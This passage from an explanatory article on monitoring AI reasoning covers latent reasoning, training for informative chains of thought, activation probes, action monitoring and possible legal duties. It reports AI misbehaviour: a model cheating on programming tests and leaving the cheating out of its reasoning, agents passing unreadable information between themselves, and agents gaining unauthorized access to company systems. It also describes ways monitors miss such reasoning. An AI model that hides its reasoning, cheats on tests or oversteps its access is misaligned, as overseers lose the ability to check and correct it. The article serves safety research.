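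A rise in depth is a good warning of a switch to latent reasoning, but if OpenAI's statement about Astra is right, a depth report would have shown little sign of the model's jump in mathematics without written reasoning. Depth measurements can also miss communication between agents. If one agent passes some of its stored attention data to another, they can share unreadable information while the measured depth hardly rises. Redwood suggests also tracking ability without chain of thought, by checking whether a new method raises it faster than overall ability.

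Outside review has already happened at least once. After OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded chains of thought during some of its training, it published an analysis of the consequences. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with that analysis. The reviewer's commentary drew substantially on discussions with OpenAI staff, which shows how much such a review depends on the company's cooperation.

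### Training models to write informative reasoning

A developer could also train a model to make its written reasoning more useful, rather than only protecting the text. Anwar and colleagues reward a model when its reasoning helps predict what it does next. For each prompt, the model writes several chains of thought, each followed by an output. The training program then compares how likely each output is after its own chain with how likely it is, on average, after all the chains for that prompt.

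Suppose there are four chains and the first one led to a program. The model gives that program a probability of 0.8 after the first chain, 0.1 after the second, and 0.05 after each of the others. The average is 0.25, so the program is 3.2 times as likely after its own chain as it is on average. The reward is the natural logarithm of this ratio, about 1.16, divided by the length of the output. If the program were equally likely after every chain, the reward would be zero, because a monitor that had the prompt would learn nothing more about the program by reading the chain.

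A model could earn this reward by inventing a private code. To discourage that, the method penalizes the model when the outputs that follow a given chain of thought change. It also focuses on the least informative chains, since a model may need only one uninformative chain to carry out a harmful act.

The team tried the method on a small model that had learned to cheat on programming tests and leave the cheating out of its reasoning:

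| Model | Average chain length | Cheated | Solved the task properly | Cheating flagged by the monitor | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 53 tokens | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Trained only to write more | 233 tokens | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Full method | 237 tokens | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Method without the penalty | 359 tokens | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |

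With the full method, undetected cheating fell from about 85% of attempts to about 17%. Length alone achieved very little, so extra words alone probably don't explain why OpenAI found longer chains easier to monitor. The last row shows why a developer shouldn't rely on a single score. The version without the penalty scores higher than the full method on OpenAI's g-mean² (0.44 compared with 0.36), but it raises five times as many false alarms and solves fewer than half as many tasks.

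The method also partly repaired reasoning that training for brevity had made less complete. On difficult science questions, it recovered 56% of the lost monitorability and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the lost monitorability.

One drawback is the extra text, and another is that the training changes what the model does. In the programming test, most of the improvement came from the model writing different reasoning that led to honest code, rather than from admitting to cheating. That change was welcome, but the training doesn't reward good behaviour as such, so a developer would have to test the model again afterwards.

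The thyroid cases suggest a deeper limit. The method rewards a chain for indicating what the model will do, which is valuable for catching cheats, but it doesn't directly reward the model for saying why. The reward compares chains written for the same prompt, so the patient's sex is the same in all of them. If sex sways every chain the same way, the model gets no extra reward for mentioning it.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) proved in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* that the chain must carry information about the output for monitoring to work, but that this isn't sufficient, because a weak monitor may fail to extract it. Nobody yet knows whether the gains in monitorability would survive further training or hold up against a model that actively tries to avoid detection.

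### Activations and actions

If models stop writing their reasoning down, a developer can look for it in their activations, the numbers a network computes internally. A common tool is a probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to recognise a property in those numbers. Anwar and colleagues used probes on a model with 7 billion parameters, partway through its reasoning about a harmful request, to predict whether its answer would be safe. On one benchmark, the probe had a balanced accuracy of 71%, compared with 61% and 64% for two AI monitors that read the text and 50% for guessing. The probe also did better than the monitors on the other two benchmarks.

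Probes take little compute to run and don't need written reasoning, but somebody has to know in advance what to look for and collect examples of it. A reader of the text can notice a plan that nobody had thought to label. Methods that translate activations into words, as in the filler experiments, are more flexible than probes but may miss an aim or a plan that no single word captures. Both approaches require access to the network's internals, which most customers and regulators don't have.

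Actions remain visible whatever the architecture, and they are what causes the harm. A company can block a forbidden transfer without knowing why an agent attempted it. But in OpenAI's tests, a monitor did far worse with actions and answers alone than with the reasoning, and an action may look suspicious only after the damage is done. Redwood Research points out that monitoring actions and monitoring reasoning support each other. When its actions are checked, a misbehaving agent needs a more complicated plan, and the longer reasoning this takes is easier for a monitor to catch. When its reasoning is monitored too, the agent has less opportunity to work out which actions would look ordinary, so its actions are more conspicuous.

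### Legal duties

A company that accepts the monitorability tax on its own gives an advantage to competitors that don't. This is the best argument for legal duties, since a law can impose the same burden on every company it covers.

The existing duties mostly concern reporting. The filing to the EU's AI Office that Constantin describes is a small burden on companies compared with a limit on what they may build. But companies choose whether to sign the EU's code of practice, and filing a report doesn't stop a company from releasing a model it has described as hard to monitor.

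*Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues more broadly that AI which nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that companies must not give up scrutiny to gain capability. It begins with the incidents of summer 2026, when OpenAI's internal agents spent several days gaining unauthorized access to systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After an incident like that, investigators can see from logs what the agents did, but they may depend on the written reasoning to find out what the agents were trying to do and whether they would do it again.

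A rule that models must be monitorable would be hard to write. A model's monitorability score also depends on the tests and the monitor, so a company could meet a fixed threshold by choosing easy tests. A limit on depth would be easier to define, but it wouldn't have prevented the part of Astra's progress that came from better pretraining. Requiring legible text could lead companies to train for neat prose that reveals less, as Sheffield and colleagues fear. Requiring companies to keep agents' reasoning and action logs for investigators would be simpler to enforce, but investigators would have little to read if later models did most of their reasoning in their activations.
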